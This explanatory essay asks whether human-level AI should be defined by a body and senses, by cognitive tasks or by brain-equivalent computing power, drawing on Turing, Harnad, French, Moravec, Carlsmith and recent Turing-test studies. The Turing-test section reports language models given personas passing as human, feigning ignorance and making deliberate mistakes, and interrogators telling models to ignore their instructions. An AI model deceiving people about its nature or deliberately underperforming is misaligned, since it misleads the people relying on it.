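# Should human-level AI be defined by a body and senses, or by computing power?

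## What is being compared when an AI is called human-level

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) means a machine that matches humans in ability. Many authors use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for roughly the same thing. Neither term specifies which abilities count. One long-running disagreement is over whether the machine needs a body. Some people hold that a machine can be as intelligent as a human only if it senses and acts with equipment comparable to a human's. Others think that matching human thought is enough. Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, and judgments about whether it already has, depend on which definition is used.

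A data centre could take in text and produce proofs of new theorems that mathematicians find correct and sometimes surprising. Without an arm or a camera, it could not clear a table, which most ten-year-olds can do. Whether it is human-level depends on the definition, and definitions fall into roughly three families.

Under a compute-based definition, a machine is human-level once its processing power, measured in operations per second, matches a brain's. A cognitive-task definition counts only mental tasks, or only work that a person could do through a computer. TIME, writing about Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, describes AGI as an AI that can do "practically any cognitive task a human can do". A data centre that proves theorems meets this definition if its skill extends to the rest of mental work. Under an embodied definition, a human-level machine must sense and act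 in the physical world, so the data centre fails however many theorems it proves.

Much of the dispute is about sensorimotor equipment, meaning the senses an agent uses to perceive the world and the limbs, motors or other outputs it uses to act. A person has eyes, ears, skin, hands, legs and a voice, while the data centre's only equipment is one channel for incoming text and one for outgoing text.

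### What AI researchers told Alexander Kruel

Between 2011 and 2013, Alexander Kruel, who posted on the discussion site LessWrong as XiXiDu, emailed a questionnaire to AI researchers. In an early version, he asked by what year they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of "roughly human-level machine intelligence". Several rejected the phrase. Pat Hayes replied that intelligence was too complex to put on a linear scale, and that AI systems were already superhuman in some ways and simply non-human in others. William Uther wrote that machines played chess better than the best humans and robots drove about as well as people, but no robot could clean up a child's messy bedroom. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, thought that in one sense all life on Earth has human-level intelligence, since every species has evolved for the same length of time and copes with the problems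 of its own niche. Nils Nilsson replaced the phrase with the share of human jobs that machines could do. Even Legg, who according to TIME gave Kruel a 50 per cent chance by 2028, called "human level" a rather vague term.

Kruel rewrote the question, and *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces the last version, which does not use the term "human-level". It asks about AI "roughly as good as humans (or better, perhaps unevenly)" at programming, engineering, mathematics and science. A person can do most of that work at a desk. The new wording is much clearer than the old because it is close to a definition based on cognitive tasks.

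By contrast, interviewee Leo Pape, a postdoctoral researcher at the AI institute IDSIA whose interests included robotics, made a body part of his definition: "For me, roughly human-level machine intelligence is an embodied machine." He thought such machines were so difficult to make that he expected human-level intelligence to take "at least several hundred years". He thought progress would come from long, hard work, and suggested that Kruel give the questionnaire to some roboticists. When Kruel asked for a milestone that would suggest human-level AI was within five years, Pape said he would be impressed by a team of robots that could beat professional footballers.

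Abram Demski, then a doctoral student, based his forecast on computing power and put most of his probability between 2020 and 2030. He expected the hardware for simulating a human brain to become widely available in that period, thought that less would be enough, and allowed five to ten years for software to catch up. Eray Özkural, a computer scientist, thought a machine that solves scientific problems on demand would not need a robotic body, and gave even odds of human-level AI by 2030. Different definitions cannot explain the whole gap between forecasts of 2030 and several centuries, because the forecasters also disagreed about how fast the field would move.

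Donald Loveland, who worked on automated theorem proving, came closer to a controlled comparison by estimating dates for two standards. He thought that in perhaps 20 years a machine might pass the simplest form of the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in a typed conversation. He thought "full functional replacements for humans" would take more than 100 years to reach even odds, and 200 years to reach 90 per cent. He did not say whether a replacement needs a body, though replacing a plumber would seem to require one.

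The statistics tend to leave out answers like Pape's. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) counted 37 interviewees and found median dates of 2025, 2035 and 2070 for the three probabilities, among the twenty who gave full numerical answers. The medians exclude Pape, who answered several hundred years but gave no such set of dates, and Hayes, who thought the question unanswerable. The twenty who were included found the question clear enough to give three dates, and they had not all received the same wording.

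### The argument from unequal equipment

Pape offered a definition and a date. He did not say why a body should be a requirement. The argument below is a reconstruction of how someone might get there from ordinary ideas about fair testing:

1. Intelligence shows only in what an agent does, using the senses through which it takes in the world and the limbs or other outputs through which it acts.
2. Different equipment changes what an agent can do, even if nothing else about the agent changes.
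3. So a comparison between agents with unequal equipment does not measure intelligence alone.
4. A distant supercomputer and a human being have very unequal equipment, so comparing their performance cannot show that the supercomputer is as intelligent as the human.

Equipment clearly affects performance. A surgeon wearing oven gloves would operate badly, even though she still knows everything she knew about surgery.

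The opening premise is easier to attack, because an examiner might learn something by looking inside the agent. Pei Wang, who was trying to build general-purpose AI, told Kruel that by "roughly as good as humans" he meant a system that follows roughly the same principles as humans to process information. He expected its behaviour and capabilities to differ from a person's, because its body, experience and motivation would differ. Wang thus agreed that bodies affect performance, so he chose a different standard. Compute-based definitions also depend on what is inside the agent, but an examiner can learn little from its hardware. Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, wrote in Robohub's *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014) that computing power is to intelligence as marble is to a cathedral. A builder needs a lot of marble, but also a design and the knowledge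 of how to carry it out.

Even if all the argument's premises are true, they do not establish an embodied definition of human-level AI. If unequal equipment invalidates a comparison, the comparison cannot show that a supercomputer is less intelligent than a human, or that it is as intelligent. The supercomputer's failure to clear a table is no more evidence about its intelligence than the same failure would be for a person with both arms in plaster. An objector who claims that the supercomputer is not human-level, rather than that nobody can tell, needs a further premise.

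An examiner can make the equipment equal by giving the computer a robot body or by sitting the human at a keyboard in a closed room, which is much cheaper. Both arrangements satisfy the demand for comparable equipment, and nothing in the premises favours the robot. For some tasks the inequality barely matters. A mathematician's hands do little for a proof beyond writing it down, so a theorem-proving contest between a person and a data centre is already close to fair. A table-clearing contest would not be, because the data centre has no way to move the dishes. Anyone who insists on the robot must think that handling the physical world is part of what the test should measure, or that nobody can learn to think well without it.

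### Comparison, constitution and learning

Objectors to the remote supercomputer may therefore be making quite different claims.

The comparison claim is that two agents' intelligence can be compared fairly only if their sensorimotor equipment is comparable. This is a claim about measurement, and it should be tested task by task, since it could easily hold for catching balls but not for algebra. An experimenter can test it by keeping the agent the same, changing the equipment, and measuring how much the score changes. If a person's score falls when she uses a poor interface and recovers when she gets the old one back, the score was partly a measure of the interface. If two agents keep their ranking after the experimenter gives them identical equipment, the earlier ranking was correct even though their equipment was unequal.

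The constitution claim, which is stronger, is that intelligence partly consists in having and using a body, so a machine without one lacks part of intelligence, however good its answers. Winfield makes a version of this claim in his article. "Human intelligence is embodied," he wrote, citing a book by the roboticists Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard, and he called the idea that a robot's body and mind are separable wrong and unhelpful. He thought that designers had to develop the two together and that, in 2014, they did not know how. The article is a short polemic against the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 and reports no experiment on this point. His statement is also about human intelligence. Human thinking might depend entirely on the body while some other kind of thinking did not, much as birds need feathers to fly but aeroplanes do not.

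Evidence on the constitution claim would come from cases in which the body changes while the brain and its knowledge stay intact. If a mathematician loses all use of her limbs and still proves theorems, that is evidence against the idea that intelligence consists in moving about and handling things. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that intelligence requires a body at all, since she still has a body with a heartbeat and a lifetime of past movement. Experiments can't settle the part of the claim that concerns what the word "intelligence" ought to cover.

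The learning claim is that some knowledge or skills can be acquired only through bodily experience. Some of Kruel's interviewees said something close to this. John Tromp, a computer scientist who studied the game of Go, doubted that computers would succeed at science, mathematics, engineering or programming in his lifetime, because these required too much real-world understanding and social interaction. Monica Anderson, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, thought computers would not improve at such work until they had a lot of real-world experience. She estimated that a programming task is 1 per cent about programming and 99 per cent about understanding the complicated reality behind the specification. Michael Littman, who worked on machines that learn from reward, said that intelligence involves experimenting with the world, and that anything short of the real world is good for proposing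 solutions but insufficient for evaluating them.

None of the three said that the experience had to come through the machine's own body. Books, recordings and conversation also carry information about the world. How much they carry can be tested by finding agents who have missed some kind of bodily experience and checking what they know about the things they missed. The pessimists' predictions about mathematics and programming have held up poorly, since programs without bodies now prove theorems and write software. The remaining case is waiting tables, where knowing about plates may be different from being able to carry six of them.

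Even if the learning claim is true, it requires a body only at some stage of the machine's history. An engineer can copy what one robot has learned onto a computer that has never moved anything. That computer could be fully intelligent under the learning claim but would still be missing something under the constitution claim.

### A computer with no body and a computer with a distant one

The phrase "remote supercomputer" covers two kinds of machine. One has no body and processes text or data, like the theorem-proving data centre. The other controls a robot over a communication link, using signals from the robot's cameras and touch sensors to compute commands for its motors.

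The link's bandwidth is how much information it carries per second, and its latency is the delay between sending a signal and its arrival or effect. For the machine with no body, both affect only convenience. A fifty-page proof in plain text is roughly a million bits, which even a slow connection delivers in seconds, and a half-second delay doesn't change the proof.

The machine with a robot has to sense and act while the world around the robot keeps changing. Suppose the robot knocks a cup off a table 75 centimetres high. The cup reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds. If the camera image and the returning command together spend half a second in transit, the robot will not catch the cup, however fast the computer's processors are. Bandwidth also limits the robot. A single high-definition colour camera running at 30 frames a second produces about 1.5 billion bits a second before compression.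 If the link carries a hundredth of that, the robot must compress the picture or discard parts of it before sending it, and the lost detail may include the edge of the cup.

The second machine's link is part of its sensorimotor equipment, so improving the link improves how well the computer sees and how quickly it reacts. Someone who holds only the comparison claim should be satisfied once the link and the robot are good enough, since a computer in another building can still sense and act through the robot. Winfield's position leaves more room for doubt, because if body and mind have to be designed together, a supercomputer controlling a robot built for a different controller may do poorly however good the link is.

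## Turing's choice between a machine with a body and one without

In 1948 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the digital computer in the 1930s, wrote a report called *Intelligent Machinery*. In a passage headed "Man as a machine", he observed that engineers could already imitate small parts of a person, using a microphone for an ear and a television camera for an eye. One way to build a thinking machine, he wrote, would be to take a whole man and replace every part of him with machinery. The result would have cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and motorised devices for handling things. Its electronic brain could stay in one place and control the body from a distance, but even then the machine would be immense if built with the parts of 1948. As the roboticist Rodney Brooks points out in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, many laboratories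 now control their robots remotely, from racks of computers or over the internet.

Turing considered building a machine with a body that would roam the countryside and find things out for itself. He noted that it would endanger the public and would still have no contact with food, sex or sport. He thought this was probably the "sure" way of producing a thinking machine, but rejected it as too slow and impracticable. He preferred to see what could be done with a brain "more or less without a body", with organs of sight, speech and hearing at most.

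Turing listed five fields in which a brain without a body could work: games such as chess and poker, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography, and mathematics. Games and cryptography needed little contact with the outside world, and translation and mathematics needed somewhat more. A chess machine, for example, needs only some way to tell the positions apart and announce its moves. Learning languages would be the most impressive of the five because it was the most human, but Turing thought it depended too much on sense organs and on moving about to be feasible. He did not explain why, but presumably he was thinking of how a child learns words from someone who points at things and names them.

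That doubt is a version of the learning claim, limited to one field. Otherwise, Turing objected to the body because of cost, time and public safety, and never suggested that a machine without one would be less intelligent. The practical objections remained valid for a long time. According to Brooks's *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, researchers in the early 1960s who wanted a computer to process a picture had to photograph the scene on film, make a print, and mount it on a drum that turned in front of a single light sensor. Most early work went into games, algebra and theorem proving, which needed only a keyboard and a printer.

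### The imitation game

Two years after the report, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) gave a reason other than cost for leaving out the body. He described a party game in which an interrogator puts written questions to a man and a woman in another room. The interrogator tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version now known as the Turing test, a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

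In Turing's test, all questions and answers go through a teleprinter. Turing saw an advantage in this because it drew "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". He did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The players may brag about their strength, but the interrogator cannot ask for a demonstration. Turing in effect accepted the comparison claim and gave both players the same equipment by confining the person to a keyboard.

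Turing admitted that the game still favours the human. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine could lose just because it thinks very differently from a man. Turing called this objection very strong, but thought it would not matter if a machine could play the game well. A pass is therefore much better evidence of whether a machine can think than a failure is. He also accepted that bodily differences might matter indirectly. Being unable to enjoy strawberries and cream is unimportant in itself, but it may make it harder for a machine to befriend people.

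Turing's 1948 and 1950 papers are in some tension. In 1948 he doubted that a machine with hardly any body could learn a language at all, yet the imitation game requires fluent conversation on almost any subject. In 1950 he proposed building a machine with something like a child's mind and then educating it. The machine would have no legs and might have no eyes, but Turing thought this need not matter much. He cited Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, whose case showed that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

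Helen Keller is good evidence that a person can learn a language without sight or hearing, but weaker evidence about a machine with no body, because she had touch and movement, and her teacher communicated with her through her hands. At the end of the paper, Turing also mentions the alternative of buying a machine the best sense organs available and teaching it English as one teaches a child. He did not know which approach was right and thought people should try both.

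Turing believed that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. His guesses for the brain's capacity started at ten billion digits, but he thought the brain used most of its storage for visual impressions, which a typed conversation hardly needs.

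### Harnad's Total Turing Test

The teleprinter hides both how a machine looks and what it can or cannot do away from the keyboard. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, had no objection to ignoring looks, but people do much more than type. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), he proposed a Total Turing Test, an idea he had already discussed in *Minds, Machines and Searle* (1989). The candidate has to be a robot, because it must do everything real people can do in the world of objects and people, in a way that people cannot distinguish from how a real person does it.

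One of Harnad's reasons for a total test, which requires a robot, is about scientific method. Someone who tried to write laws of motion for only some objects in some situations could find endless wrong laws that fitted. Similarly, many wrong models of the mind can match a small part of human behaviour, but fewer survive as they have to match more of it. This is a good reason for a scientist who wants to explain human minds to insist on a robot, and *Minds, Machines and Turing* (Harnad, 2000) calls a test at this level the appropriate target for cognitive science. A data centre that proves theorems but fails the total test would be a poor model of a human being, but this argument gives no reason to deny that it is intelligent just because it works differently from a person.

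Harnad argued that someone can't learn a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language unless they can already connect some words to things outside the dictionary. Otherwise, each definition leads only to more unknown words. He called this the symbol grounding problem. He thought a machine would likewise need to have connected words to objects by using its own senses and movements to interact with them. If he is right, a machine that has only handled text lacks understanding, which is a much more serious shortcoming than being unlike a person.

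He supported this by observing that many species can perceive and move without having language, while he knew of none that has language without being able to perceive and move. This is weak evidence about machines, because an animal that could not perceive or move would usually starve, so evolution had little chance to produce a talking creature without a body, even if one is possible. The dictionary argument is better, but like the learning claim in general, it requires only some past contact with objects. Harnad himself wrote that the robotic abilities behind good conversation might be "only latent".

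Harnad also drew on the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which the philosopher John Searle imagines following a computer program by hand. He takes in Chinese symbols, looks up rules that depend only on their shapes, and sends out symbols that make sense to Chinese readers. He understands no Chinese, so he concludes that a computer running the program would not understand it either. Harnad thought this defeated the typed test but not the total one. To imitate a machine that sees, Searle would also have to do the work of its light sensors. If he takes only the sensors' output, he is not doing everything the machine does, and if he looks at the objects himself, he is seeing.

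This reply supports the case for the robot less than it may seem. Any machine with a light sensor, such as a bank's automatic door, would escape Searle's argument in the same way, and nobody takes that as a sign of a mind. Harnad accepted that no behavioural test can guarantee that a machine has a mind. In *Reaping the Whirlwind*, Hauser (1993) objected that if behaviour gives not even probable grounds for attributing thought, as Harnad also held, it is hard to see why more behaviour should make a better test.

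People with disabilities pose another problem for the total test. A blind or paralysed person cannot do everything other people do, so failing the test cannot show a lack of intelligence. Harnad replied, in the case of blindness, that researchers should capture the normal case before they model exceptions. That is sensible research advice, but the test still cannot rule anyone out. He also doubted that a person could lose every sense and still have a mind, which may be true but is harder to check.

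### French's seagulls and invented words

Robert French, a cognitive scientist, thought the typed test was already too hard. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) describes an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there decide to certify that a machine can fly only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Anything that passes can certainly fly, but helicopters, jets and hummingbirds all fail, so the philosophers are only testing for the ability to fly like a local seagull.

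French argued that the Turing test works in the same way, because an interrogator can ask what he called subcognitive questions, which probe associations that people are not aware of having. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog". An interrogator could measure such times in a group of people the day before, give both players the same task, and pick the player whose times are closer to the group's average as the human. She could also ask the players to rate, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear, or dry leaves as hiding places. No dictionary lists the answers, and French thought a machine could not match people's ratings unless it had lived a human life.

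The body matters here because it shapes those associations. French imagined a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. It would experience bicycles, long trousers and crowded hallways differently, and enough typed questions would expose it. If so, the teleprinter does not hide the body. French later concluded, in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), that Harnad's robot version was unnecessary because only something with a body essentially identical to a human one could pass the ordinary test. He compared the test to a test of strength that uses a 25-tonne rock, which would prove that anyone who passed was strong but which nobody will ever pass.

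So even if every step of French's argument is right, it isn't evidence that a machine without a body lacks intelligence. Nobody thinks the position of the eyes is essential to intelligence, and French wrote that the human network of associations is "definitely not necessary to intelligence in general", though he did think that any intelligence needs some such network. A defender of an embodied definition can cite him to show that having a body affects thought, but not to show that thought is worse without that effect.

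### What happened when people ran the test

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released the first results of a three-party Turing test in 2025 and published the full study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, in 2026. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at once for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The study compared three language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it, with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. In some games, the researchers told the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the results from 1,023 games.

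| Machine | Persona | Interrogators who picked the machine | Interrogators who picked the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | yes | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | no | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | no | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% | 79% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did better than the real people it played against. Even without it, GPT-4.5 and Llama met the standard in Turing's forecast, about 25 years later than he predicted, because interrogators were right less than 70 per cent of the time. Against the undergraduates alone, the two models narrowly missed that standard. Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each, replacing GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. Across the experiments, three systems with suitable instructions passed at least 50 per cent of the time.

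The effect of the persona supports French's view of what the test measures. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability in both conditions, yet a paragraph about slang and shyness doubled its score. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said of the test that "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness", though one could argue that working out how to seem human is itself a kind of social intelligence, which the model lacked until someone told it what to do. Part of seeming human, however, is seeming to know less. Some interrogators correctly picked the person because the person did not know something that "any AI should know". A data centre that answered honestly about its theorems would lose. Turing expected this in 1950, when he wrote that a machine playing the game would put deliberate mistakes into its arithmetic.

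French's prediction that bodily experience would expose the machine has done less well. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective that interrogators asked. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because the models' training text is full of descriptions of experiences like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the machine to ignore its instructions, though few tried this, and those who did may have been better interrogators. In *A moral Turing test*, people judged whether a human or a language model had written the justification for a choice. They were right more often than chance but less than 75 per cent of the time, and the cues that influenced them included length and typing errors, which have little to do with having a body.

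None of these interrogators did what French recommended. They had not polled anyone beforehand, and they could not have used reaction times, because Jones and Bergen delayed the machines' replies according to the length of the messages. A much larger study by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, comes closest to his method. They collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, including word association, and ran 72,191 tests with human and AI judges. They describe the gap between humans and AI as narrowing, so a rigorous interrogator may still be able to tell them apart. AI judges may not be much help, since Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports that seven chatbots acting as judges caught only three AI participants in 98 tests.

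French's reasoning has a weakness that was hard to see in 1990. He assumed that a machine without human experience could get human associations only if programmers put them in, by hand or from a theory, and he was right that this was hopeless. He did not consider that a machine might learn them from the writing of millions of people who have fallen off bicycles and hidden in leaves. People blind from birth also learn about colours from what others say, so the question of how far such learning can go applies to humans too.

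Llama's result is the most awkward for Harnad. GPT-4.5 can also take in images, but this version of Llama handles only text and has never had a camera or a limb. Harnad strongly doubted that a machine could pass the typed test without a robot's capacities. But his test had no time limit, and he wrote of questioning that lasted a lifetime. Fifteen minutes of chat therefore shows only that a short, convincing conversation doesn't require a body. Harnad could add that the model's words are still ungrounded and that no typed test could show otherwise, because he claims a machine might type perfectly and understand nothing.

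These experiments did not test the robotic performance he demanded, because no machine had to pick anything up. A later proposal in the same spirit, *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), describes an "embodied Turing test" in which an artificial animal must behave indistinguishably from a real one, such as a beaver building a dam. No AI system was close to passing at the time. The artificial beaver may be a robot or a simulation, so even this test does not require a physical body.

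## Moravec's estimate of the computing power of a brain

Turing's forecast for the imitation game drew on a guess about how much a brain can store. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how fast a brain computes. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers get better hardware, and predicted that cheap computers would match the brain's computing power in the 2020s.

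He measured speed in MIPS, which stands for millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step, such as adding two numbers.

### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understood it better than almost any other part of the nervous system, and engineers had already written robot vision programs that did similar work. The retina has about 100 million nerve cells and sends its results to the brain along about a million fibres. Each fibre signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. Moravec estimated that the retina processes about ten images a second.

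A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in a video image. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 patches × 100 instructions × 10 images a second, or a billion instructions a second (1,000 MIPS).

The brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec put at 100,000 times the size of the retina. Multiplying his estimate of 1,000 MIPS for the retina by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

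The multiplication by 100,000 is much rougher than the rest. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Its volume is therefore at most 0.05 cubic centimetres, and the brain is at least 30,000 times as large. His figure of 100,000 would require the retina to be less than a third of that maximum size. Seven years earlier, in *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) started from the same speed for the retina but estimated 10¹³ operations a second for the brain, a tenth of the later figure.

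Moravec used chess to check his estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer of about 3 million MIPS while it played chess, or a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because nobody had measured what fraction Kasparov used, and a tenth or a hundredth would have been about as plausible.

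In 1998, the most powerful supercomputers did a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to exceed the computing power of a brain within a decade. But supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars, and he doubted that anyone would use one to imitate a person when millions of people were available for less. He thought machines with human-like performance would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

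His date therefore depends on the price of computing. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. Individual AI programs ran at about 500 MIPS in 1998, so reaching 100 million MIPS required a 200,000-fold increase, or between 17 and 18 doublings. At one doubling a year, that would happen around 2016. At one every 18 months it would happen around 2024, and at one every two years around 2033. Moravec forecast that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030, which allowed for progress to slow somewhat.

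### Is the retina a fair sample?

The journal published readers' objections along with Moravec's replies. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Robin Hanson (1998), then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, complained that Moravec had not anticipated obvious objections. Moravec agreed that he had written a popular chapter, and said he was better at making up ideas than defending them.

Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote a study of how to simulate a whole brain, doubted that the retina was representative of the rest of the brain. The retina is a highly optimised, repetitive structure that has to be flat to work, whereas the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network. He also preferred to compare neuron counts rather than volumes, and by his count the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Multiplying Moravec's 1,000 MIPS for the retina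 by that ratio gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS, which is a hundredth to a tenth of Moravec's 100 million for the brain. Sandberg nevertheless concluded that Moravec's estimate might be ten or a hundred times too small, which contradicts this calculation.

Sandberg's second calculation gives a figure a hundred times Moravec's. He divided the cortex into about 10⁸ columns of roughly 100 neurons each, and assumed that each column connects to about 1 per cent of the others, which makes 10¹⁴ links. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal takes one instruction to process, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions a second, or 10¹⁰ MIPS.

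Moravec admitted that the retina was not typical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for it. He defended using volume by arguing that evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, so it should get the most computing out of each unit of volume. He thought counting signals would reveal little, because what matters is the result of a computation and not "the fuss in doing it".

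Sandberg's method resembles the one Joseph Carlsmith trusted most in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimated that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and that each receives 0.1 to 1 signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per signal gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at less than 10 per cent.

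Carlsmith gave less weight to estimates based on the retina. He called Moravec's estimate incomplete because retinas do more than detect edges and movement. They also anticipate where a moving object will be, adjust to different light levels, and suppress vision while the eye jumps between points.

Counting parts can also give the wrong answer, as Carlsmith illustrated with Nvidia's V100, a chip for AI work. Someone who did not understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per clock tick and get 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, which is 200,000 times the roughly 10¹⁴ that the V100 actually does. A count of the brain's signals could be too high for the same reason, but it could also be too low. One research group needed a large artificial network to predict the output of a detailed model of a single cortical neuron, and at that rate a whole brain would take about 2 × 10²¹ operations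 a second.

Carlsmith puts the V100's 2020 price at about $10,000. The table shows how many V100s would be needed to reach the processing speed in each estimate, treating Moravec's instructions and Carlsmith's arithmetic operations as roughly equivalent.

| Estimate | Operations a second | V100s needed | Price of the chips in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1991; bottom of Carlsmith's range | 10¹³ | a tenth of one | $1,000 |
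| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 1 | $10,000 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 10 | $100,000 |
| Sandberg, 1998 | 10¹⁶ | 100 | $1 million |
| Carlsmith, top of the range | 10¹⁷ | 1,000 | $10 million |

Moravec's forecast about processors was fairly accurate. By 2020 one chip had the speed he specified, but at ten times the price he forecast. That price would fall to $1,000 by 2030 if it halved every three years, which is slower than any rate he reported. Even if Sandberg was right and the brain's computing power is a hundred times higher than Moravec estimated, reaching it at the same price would take fewer than seven more doublings of speed.

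Matching the brain requires memory as well as speed. Moravec estimated that the brain stores 100 million megabytes, at one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, and one V100 holds only a tiny fraction of that. Carlsmith warned that memory, and the time it takes to move data in and out of it, often limit AI systems in practice.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec is best known for observing that reasoning is easier to program than perception and movement. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to computers that had been running reasoning programs. The programs reasoned about as well as first-year college students, but the robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. Moravec called this much worse than a six-month-old child. Twenty years later, Carnegie Mellon had two chess computers that ranked among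 the world's top 100 players when someone typed in the moves, but roboticists could build only a complex and unreliable machine for finding and moving the pieces.

Moravec's paradox is that things people find easy, such as seeing and walking, are often hard for machines, while things people find hard, such as chess and long calculations, are often easy for machines. Moravec explained this by evolution. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. People don't notice these skills because everyone has them, as do most animals. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thought humans were not very good at it but had nothing better to compare themselves with before computers.

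This explanation is plausible but untested. Moravec wrote only that the pattern was "not hard to rationalize in evolutionary terms". Another explanation, which could be true alongside the first, is that people have written a great deal about mathematics and chess but very little about how hard to squeeze an egg, so programmers had less to work with for physical skills.

If Moravec was right about evolution, his figure of 100 million MIPS is an odd standard for a machine without a body. It estimates the power of the whole brain, and he thought much of that power goes into perceiving and moving. In 1991 he wrote that imitating some aspects of rational thought seemed to be only about a millionth of the problem. On that view, a machine could match people at proving theorems with far less computing power than a brain. Although Moravec based his forecast on computing power, its target was a machine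 with a body. He predicted that computers "suitable for humanlike robots" would appear in the 2020s.

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps control movement and has about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons. Carlsmith describes reports of a very small number of people who have no cerebellum, some of whom have only mildly impaired intelligence, though other researchers dispute such claims and the condition can damage control of movement. He did not cut his estimate by 80 per cent, partly because the cerebellum accounts for only about a tenth of the brain's mass and probably of its energy use. He also wanted a figure for every task a brain can perform, and surgery and calligraphy may need a cerebellum. An estimate for mathematics alone could leave those tasks out, so the brain's computing power, like human-level ability, depends on which tasks are counted.

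Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that rising water floods as computers improve. Arithmetic and rote memory lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. By 1998 the water had reached the foothills, and Moravec expected it to cover the peaks by about 2048. He therefore expected full human ability about twenty years after the hardware for it, although he spoke of "AI around 2020" in a reply to another reader.

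Machines now match people at the skills Moravec placed in the foothills, as he predicted. He drew social interaction as a single peak, but some parts of it have proved easier for machines than others. Language models can pass for people in fifteen minutes of typed conversation, which is a large part of social life but requires no face, voice or hands. Machines could do this long before they could clear a table as reliably as a ten-year-old.

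### Knowledge, and where it comes from

Moravec based his claim that hardware determines how fast AI progresses partly on history. He wrote that the computers available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 because researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones, which would explain why the field seemed to make no progress. Once the available power began to double every year, programs started reading text, recognising speech and driving robots across the country.

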